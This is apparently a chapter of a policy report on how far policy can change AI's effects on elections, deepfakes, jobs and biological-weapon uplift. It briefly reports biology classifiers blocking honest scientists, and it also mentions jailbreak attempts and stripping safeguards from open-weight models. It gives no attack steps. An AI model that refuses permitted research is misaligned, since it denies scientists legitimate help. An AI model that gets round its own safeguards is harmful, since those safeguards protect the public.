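The sceptics have the better evidence on fake clips and images, at least up to 2024. That evidence is much less informative about conversations with AI, which were rare in those campaigns. The disagreement is now largely about whether people will talk politics with AI at length without being paid to.

If they do, most will probably use a chatbot they already have, so a few companies will have a great deal of influence. As Hackenburg's team point out, developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers could also use their models to correct false beliefs. Waldron describes a study in which arguments from chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. So although the effect of one persuasive conversation is robust, the combined effect of the most popular chatbots on public opinion is actor-dependent.

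### Watermarks, labels and ranking

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect in an image, video or sound. A provenance record is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. OpenAI uses both for its images. The watermark, SynthID, can survive a screenshot, while the record, in the C2PA format, holds more detail but is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* also previews a public tool that checks whether an image came from the company's own products, and acknowledges that such tools are not a complete solution.

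Marks help viewers only if several companies do their part:

*share of fakes labelled = share made with marking tools × share of marks that survive × share that platforms check*

If these shares were 70%, 80% and 50%, viewers would see a label on only 28% of fakes. The fakes that matter most would probably be among the other 72%, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose an open-weight model and turn off its watermark.

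European Union law now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. For systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026, a grace period ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law should raise the first share in the formula, but it does not make marks harder to remove, and regulators cannot easily find a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

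In the United States, Congress has not regulated AI in political ads, and state laws differ. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. A federal disclosure requirement could therefore considerably change what viewers know about an ad, but it would probably change what they believe much less. Hackenburg and colleagues report that researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded many of them.

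Labels identifying content as AI-generated should work better on fake recordings than on arguments. A fake recording deceives people only if they think the event happened, but an argument for lower taxes is just as good or bad whoever wrote it.

A label has more influence when a platform uses it to decide how many people see a post, as Meta has said it will do with realistic AI content. Hackenburg's team note that online posts vary far more in audience size than in persuasiveness, so cutting a post's audience can do more than making it less persuasive. Halving the audience roughly halves the total effect. People who want to spread a fake can still buy ads, post on another platform or send it through private chats.

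### Trust in genuine recordings

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny what really happened. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in surveys of more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. The surveys predate convincing AI video, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

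Watermarking AI images does little against misinformation, because a picture without a watermark may still be fake. A better approach is to record the origin of genuine footage. A camera can attach a signed provenance record when someone films an event, and anyone can later check whether the file has changed. This works only if phone makers add the feature, editing software preserves the record and platforms display it. No single company can do all of that, so the outcome depends on coordination.

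Even a well-designed system for signing footage would leave gaps. Old phones will not sign their footage, and a witness in a dictatorship may have good reason to remove any record of who filmed. If people learn to distrust everything without a signature, they might dismiss these recordings more readily than before. A record also cannot stop a politician from denying an authentic video, though it gives journalists a quick way to answer the denial.

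### The European ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The picture can humiliate the victim even if everyone knows it is fake, so labels and watermarks do almost nothing to prevent the harm. Policy has to make the pictures harder to produce or share.

An EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) that companies may not sell AI systems in the EU without adequate technical safeguards, such as software that detects abuse. General image generators therefore need these safeguards too. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

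The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but there are reasons to expect it to work better than a ban on political deepfakes. Many users of these apps have little technical skill and want a result in seconds. The apps need a listing in an app store or a company to host their website, and usually a way to take payments. Apple and Google run the main app stores, and hosts and payment companies would rather drop a small customer than risk a large fine. The market also seems fairly concentrated. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites that had 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

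A ban on political fakes would have to separate deception from satire, and that distinction is often a matter of opinion. It is usually much easier to tell whether a picture shows a real person naked and whether that person consented.

A determined person's ability to make such a picture is robust. Someone with a suitable computer can still run an open-weight image model at home, and operators outside the EU can open a new website after losing an old one. But the number of Europeans who use such apps in 2027 is actor-dependent, because a few companies can make the apps much harder to find and pay for.

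### When chatbots get voting rules wrong

Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody intends it. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 29% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The chatbots handled false claims much better. When users asked leading questions about matters such as voting by noncitizens, no chatbot endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

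The large differences between companies suggest that each could do much to reduce its own errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic had matched OpenAI, its model's share of flawed answers would have fallen by 25 percentage points, from 36% to 11%. Every company's answers were worse in Spanish, but GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points of accuracy, while three of the others lost more than 20.

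The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers asked each question only once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users get. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the errors may be less common elsewhere.

At least one company has improved its chatbot after outsiders found faults. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, AlgorithmWatch's report on the 2024 German state elections, says the group's research made Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against German-language election misinformation substantially more reliable. Microsoft did not need a new law or its rivals' agreement to make the change. But AlgorithmWatch had much less access to data on other chatbots, and companies are less likely to fix faults that nobody can show them. Giving researchers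 a legal right to test chatbots at scale could therefore help, even if the law set no standard of accuracy.

Some chatbot errors come from websites that AI companies don't control. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to receive trusted election data, but this did not prevent significant errors. The chatbots had often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. A developer can't remove those sites from the web, but it can tell its chatbot to prefer official ones, and election offices can make their pages easier for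 chatbots to read.

A company could also avoid most of these errors by having its chatbot decline such questions and link to the state election office. That would make the chatbot less useful, and a voter who wanted a quick answer could ask a rival's chatbot instead.

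## How far could policy change job losses from AI?

One company can correct what its chatbot tells voters, but millions of employers decide how many people lose work to AI. The prediction that AI will take jobs also combines several outcomes, and policy can change some of them much more than others. For call-centre work in the United States, they might be:

- what AI can do: by 2028, software can resolve most customers' calls as well as a trained person
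- how fast employers adopt it: by 2030, software does resolve most of those calls
- which workers lose work: most people who lose call-centre jobs by 2030 are over 50
- who receives the income: in 2030, households that lost a call-centre wage have less than 80% of their former income.

AI's capabilities are the hardest outcome for policy to change, because only an agreement among most developers could hold them back. Policy can change people's incomes most easily, since a single legislature can tax and redistribute them.

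### What AI can already do

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete to a professional standard. Its 240 real projects come from 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the paid professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

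*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

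Some of the rise in scores up to July came from a better setup for the agents. The testers gave each one up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts. An employer could do the same, so the higher scores are still a fair guide to what AI can do at work. But the projects are self-contained, unlike most jobs. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want.

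A rising score can change an employer's decision quite suddenly. If a client discards every failed attempt, then

*cost per usable project = cost per attempt / success rate*

The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, a usable project would cost up to $949, well above the professionals' average of about $580. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, it would cost up to $363. The client must also pay somebody to check for failures, which are hard to spot. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.25%.

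Policy can do little about AI's ability to do people's jobs, because rival developers and open-weight models would soon replace any company that refused to sell. American and Chinese developers could do much more by acting together, but their governments' announcements so far concern safety and military use.

### What payroll records show

AI has not yet had a visible effect on total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

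Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with what would have happened if the exposed group had kept pace, is

*1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%*

It was 15% in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people use it more as an aid.

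Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it. Some of the trends had begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release. The gap also shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it compares Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots with similar ones that did not. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that include software developers, journalists and office clerks. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on either. Young Danes had lost ground in exposed occupations too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline. Most users said they spent the saved time on other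 tasks.

The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do very little paid work. Comparing workplaces with and without AI also misses any effect that reaches both. An employer without AI might stop hiring because it expects to buy AI next year or is losing customers to a rival that already uses it.

Evidence from France is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted a software job but works in a shop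 still counts as employed.

National statistics cannot settle whether AI is replacing workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Both figures are what we would expect if AI were replacing workers. But output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, and about three of those seven years came before ChatGPT was released.

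Most of the fall in workers' share of national income happened before 2010. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits the recent productivity gains mainly to ordinary automation, cost control and capital spending, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). AI may have contributed too, but nobody can tell how much from these totals.

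### The telephone operators

The automation of telephone exchanges shows that the same machine can affect people who already have a job very differently from people who have yet to start one. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing such switches on a large scale only around 1920 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. In the meantime, connecting calls was one of the most common jobs for young American women.

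AT&T converted its exchanges city by city, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare cities before and after the change. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), they found that the number of young women working as operators fell by at least half almost at once. Yet the next generation of young women was about as likely to have a job, because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. The existing operators did worse, and ten years later they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

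In the ADP data, the burden falls instead on people looking for their first job. There is also less reason to expect other work to absorb them, because AI can do much of the work of both telephone operators and secretaries, whereas switches replaced only the operators. AT&T took decades to install heavy equipment in every exchange, while an employer can open an account with an AI company in an afternoon.

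### Slowing adoption

American tax law gives employers a reason to prefer machines to workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that labour was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, while equipment and software were taxed at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. The tax saving may lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine that does the job slightly less efficiently. In their model, the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4% and workers' share of income by 0.8 percentage points.

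Those are calculations, but the measured effects of one large tax break suggest the opposite. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) examined "bonus depreciation", which lets American firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. It found that factories that benefited more bought more equipment and also employed more people. Cheaper equipment lowered their costs, so they expanded, and the new machines needed operators. If AI had the same effect, a tax on it would eliminate jobs. The comparison may not hold for software that needs no operator, so it is uncertain whether a robot tax would save jobs or eliminate them.

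The evidence for cutting the tax on labour is better. Sweden lowered the payroll tax that employers paid for young workers from 31% to about 15%. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) compared these workers with slightly older ones and found that the cut raised youth employment by 2 to 3 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 19% shortfall in the ADP data, though the two figures have different bases. A similar cut would help the right age group, but it would also subsidise many jobs that would have existed anyway.

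Governments can also require a human to do the work. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and Oregon kept a similar ban for more than 70 years. Economists have estimated that such bans cost drivers a few cents a gallon. The bans preserved a job that had almost disappeared elsewhere, which is strong evidence that a law can hold back a cheaper technology for generations. They are easy to enforce because inspectors can see who is pumping, and drivers can't avoid them by buying petrol online. New York's restrictions on replacing public employees with AI are similarly hard to avoid, since the state's residents can't renew a driving licence anywhere else.

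A rule that only requires a person to approve what software decides may save very few jobs. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, one doctor could sign off a claims department's work. To protect jobs, a rule would have to limit how many cases each person handles, as some nurse staffing laws do.

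### What unions have won

Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI, or from reducing their credit and pay by treating a machine's draft as the original material. The contract protected the terms of each job from AI, but it did not control the number of jobs or oblige studios to make more programmes. Television writing jobs fell 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to the Writers Guild of America West, mostly because the strike halted production and streaming companies were cutting back.

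Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts came closer to controlling job losses. They struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment. Employers may add partly automated cranes if they also add workers. The union could demand this because importers have few other ways to bring in containers. Most workers lack that advantage, and only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union.

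Longshoremen on the West Coast made a different bargain in 1960, just as container shipping was beginning. They let employers mechanise, and in return employers promised not to lay off registered workers and paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The ports still came to need far fewer people, but under the agreement jobs were lost through retirement instead of dismissal, and existing workers received part of the savings. The agreement did nothing for the young men who would otherwise have become longshoremen later.

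### Helping people who lose their jobs

Retraining has a mixed record. The US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost work to foreign competition. Chance largely decided whether an application went to a lenient or a strict investigator, so Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, but by the end of the decade their yearly earnings were no higher than the others'. One likely reason is that their new skills went out of date, which might happen faster with AI.

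Programmes that train people for a particular industry, with employers involved, have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials in which such programmes raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. But these programmes are fairly small and screen applicants carefully. If a government offered the same course to a million former clerks, many would not pass the screening, and the rest would compete for the same vacancies.

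Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. Under the American version, a worker over 50 who had earned $45,000 and found a job at $35,000 could receive half of the lost $10,000 each year for two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost. Few policies have such good evidence behind them, so the obstacle is getting wage insurance adopted. The wider programme it belongs to has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022.

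Training and wage insurance work only if there are other jobs to take. They would suit the 6.1 million Americans whom Manning and colleagues count as highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, if AI displaces them gradually. Wage insurance cannot help a 23-year-old who has never been hired, because they have no previous wage to insure. If the ADP pattern continues, hiring subsidies like Sweden's tax cut would reach more of the people affected.

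### Who gets the money

Countries with much the same technology distribute income very differently. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In OECD data, the coefficient for income before taxes and benefits is about 0.5 in both France and the United States. After taxes and benefits, it falls to about 0.3 in France and 0.4 in the United States. Part of the French reduction comes from public pensions, which support many people who would otherwise have saved for themselves. Even so, these figures suggest that technology alone does not determine how income is distributed.

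The simplest policy is to give people cash. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Texas and Illinois in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Critics of guaranteed incomes regard this as a serious drawback. It would matter much less if AI had made jobs scarce, because someone else might want those hours.

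Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The fund is a useful model for AI policy because residents share the returns on capital whether or not they work.

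Neither case shows what would happen if cash replaced most people's wages. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. A government could raise that much, since several European countries already tax a far larger share of output than the United States does, but American voters might not accept it. Workers have often won a share of new wealth by threatening to strike, and people nobody needs to employ cannot make that threat. The income outcome is therefore easiest to change before large job losses happen, while workers still have some bargaining power.

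### Can AI be steered towards helping workers?

Some economists want governments to intervene earlier, by influencing what developers build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies have often chosen between machines that replace workers and machines that make them more useful, and that governments can influence the choice through taxes, research grants and support for unions. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson similarly argues that engineers, executives and officials all have too much incentive to favor AI that imitates human abilities, and that workers whose skills complement AI keep more bargaining power than workers it replaces.

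The ADP data give this idea some support, since employment held up where people used AI as an aid. But the nature of the work may explain both why people used AI that way and why employment held up. If AI can't yet do a nurse's job alone, nurses will use it as an aid and hospitals will keep hiring nurses, regardless of what kind of AI anyone has chosen to build.

The usual reply, made in the Mechanize essay, is that AI that fully replaces workers will win because a firm that no longer needs the worker saves the whole wage. Experiments on human–AI teams suggest when this is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them and found that, on average, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams tended to beat both when the human was stronger, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, partly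 because people overruled good advice. Chess went through both stages. In 2005, amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but today a human partner adds little to a strong program.

A tool that assists workers may sell only until AI can do the task better alone. Steering AI development toward such tools could protect jobs for longer where customers want a person, as in childcare, or where someone must be legally responsible for a decision. Elsewhere, it mostly delays job losses.

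Tools that help workers can also reduce employment. If prices fall in proportion to productivity, then

*employment ∝ A^(ε − 1)*

where *A* is output per worker and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose an AI assistant makes accountants 20% more productive. If *ε* is 0.5, clients buy only a little more accounting, and employment falls by about 9%. If *ε* is 1.5, it rises by about 10%. A government that subsidised the assistant would have steered AI exactly as Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson recommend, and could still end up with fewer accountants.

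### What competition between countries does to each lever

A country that slows automation raises costs for its own firms, which helps their foreign rivals. This weakens the policy more when customers can buy the same work from abroad.

| Lever | What it mainly changes | Effect of foreign competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Speed of adoption | Strong for work that firms can move abroad, such as call centres |
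| Rule requiring a human | Speed of adoption | Weak for local services, strong for online ones |
| Union contract | Speed of adoption and who loses work | Weak at ports, stronger in film production |
| Retraining and wage insurance | Who loses work, and for how long | Weak |
| Cash payments | Who receives the income | Weak on the payments, strong on some taxes that fund them |
| Steering development | What AI does | Strong, because foreign developers can sell substitutes |

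When firms compete across borders, a policy meant to save jobs can move them abroad instead. If Britain taxed AI in its call centres, a British bank could send its calls to an automated centre in another country, and Britain would lose both the jobs and the tax. A tax on the bank's use of AI in any country would cover those calls, but tax officials would have to find out which ones a machine had answered. For haircuts or school lessons, the competitive pressure that Critch describes is mostly domestic, so a national law can relieve it by binding every firm in the market.

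Wage insurance and retraining face hardly any such pressure. Firms can still automate, and the government then spends money on the people affected, so employers have no reason to leave. Denmark makes it easy to dismiss workers and supports the unemployed generously, and its exporters compete well.

Taxing the profits from AI is harder, because companies can shift profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, which reduces the incentive to shift them. In 2025 the G7 countries, under American pressure, agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from important parts of the minimum tax. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies.

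Countries without leading AI companies have the most difficulty taxing the gains from automation. If a Canadian firm replaces its clerks with an American model, part of the clerks' former wages becomes income for a company in California. Canada could tax the Canadian firm, but it has less power over the company that sold the model. In June 2025, Canada withdrew a planned 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

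## How far could policy change the help AI gives to makers of biological weapons?

AI that can do skilled work for an employer can also do some of it for a person who wants to start an epidemic. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning the ability AI adds beyond what someone could do with other available resources, such as a search engine or a textbook.

A government that cannot stop biological knowledge from spreading with every new AI model may still be able to restrict the materials for a weapon and reduce the deaths it causes. Materials such as made-to-order DNA pass through fairly few suppliers. The number of people an outbreak kills depends largely on public health, including how soon doctors notice it and how quickly vaccines arrive.

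### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

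Four of the people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, but a fivefold improvement looks unlikely.

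Most forecasters had expected many more novices to finish. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 superforecasters and experts what share would finish, and the median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the skills are to learn.

### Stronger results on computers and with experts

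AI helps much more with work that people can do at a desk. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models did even better without the novices. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results were less conclusive on tasks it had to carry out as an agent.

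Experts also seem to gain more from AI than they used to. In early 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4 to biologists and students and found no statistically significant improvement in their written plans. Two years later, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders still judged none of the plans fully workable.

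System cards, which developers publish with new models, add to this evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 assessed the model against two thresholds. A model passes the *known-weapons* threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use an existing type of weapon. It passes the *novel-weapons* threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic is not certain that Mythos 5 passes the known-weapons threshold, but treats it as if it does. It judged that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, though this was much less clear than for earlier models.

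One exercise made the judgment difficult. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and all six teams had Mythos 5. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The ranking is consistent with the model having cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to rule out a smaller remaining advantage.

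Tests of later models have not changed these conclusions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached both again, "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results for November's model, which saved teams more time than a weaker Claude model did. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misidentified small variations on existing work as new ideas.

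Anthropic sets these thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Its *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the novel-weapons threshold in August. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have reversed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks the company to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent assessments. Laws could require this, as they do for aircraft safety.

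### Why the trial does not settle the question for late 2026

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. They often gave wrong answers on the hardest tasks, and beginners could not tell that the answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and people have had another year of practice using AI. In 2025, 40% of the participants with AI never sent a model a photograph of their work, although a picture of a failed experiment can show what went wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

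Better models may still not help beginners much. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, and people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. If beginners fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, a model that knows more biology will not fix the problem. The trial also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory equipment and materials.

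After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since the 2030 forecast is less than half of what they had first expected for 2025. Forecasters in this field have also underestimated AI's progress, for example by expecting it to match expert virologists on a written test later than it did.

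### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Sceptics argue that a lack of information never stopped people from making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do have had textbooks and the internet for decades. The trial supports this view, because people without AI finished about as often as people with it.

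AI companies may also gain from warnings about their own products. Warning that a model is dangerous makes it sound powerful, and a ban on powerful open-weight models would remove cheaper competitors. But commercial interest does not explain everything these companies do, since their safeguards lose them customers.

The forecasters moved slightly towards the sceptics. Of the 65 who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. In their view, then, even a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only roughly double the risk from the 0.3% they estimated before the trial, presumably because an attacker needs much more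 than laboratory skill.

The sceptics have the better evidence on novices using 2025 models, but their case is weaker for people who already have some training. The FBI concluded that a government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. As an invented example, suppose 100 novices and two experts try to make a weapon, and each novice has a 0.01% chance of success and each expert a 5% chance. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds 0.01 expected successes among the novices and 0.1 among the experts, so a trial of novices could miss most of the danger.

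### What policy can reach

| Part of the problem | Outcome | Class | How long the class is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | By the end of 2027, anyone can download a model that beats most virologists on written questions | Robust | Permanently |
| Help that replaces rare experts | By the end of 2027, anyone can use a model that passes the novel-weapons threshold | Actor-dependent until a model passes it, then coordination-dependent | Under a year after the first such model |
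| Materials | In 2028, a customer whom nobody has vetted can buy dangerous DNA from an American supplier | Actor-dependent | A few years, or longer if screening keeps up with technology |
| Harm | A new disease that appears in 2030 kills more than 100,000 Americans within a year | Actor-dependent | Decades |

The periods are judgements, and the one for materials is the least certain.

### Developers' safeguards

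A developer can stop most people from using its best model for weapons work. Anthropic releases the same model in two forms. The public gets Fable, which has *classifiers*, programs that check conversations for risky biology. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects it, the app passes the question to a less capable Claude model. Organisations that do beneficial biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for Mythos, the version with looser restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, even before the company adds classifiers, Astra is much better than its predecessors at refusing people who try to trick it into giving harmful help, including with biology.

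These safeguards also block honest scientists, because the same knowledge can serve a vaccine researcher or an attacker. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. No regulator had to approve the change. Scientists blocked by one company's model can try another's, so companies face competitive pressure to loosen their filters. Common rules for vetting biologists would reduce that pressure, since every company would have to turn away the same people.

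Safeguards work mainly against individuals and small groups, and less against governments. Anthropic thinks a determined, sophisticated and well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. A state that wanted to repeat the Soviet weapons programme could also hire its own experts.

Safeguards stop working once a model's weights are public, because anyone can remove them. On general measures, open-weight models are about three to ten months behind closed ones. If biology follows the same pattern, then by April 2027 at the latest, a downloadable model will match what Mythos 5 could do in June 2026. The models used in the Active Site trial already have downloadable equivalents. For example, Kimi K2.5 roughly matches GPT-5, which participants used in the last weeks of the trial.

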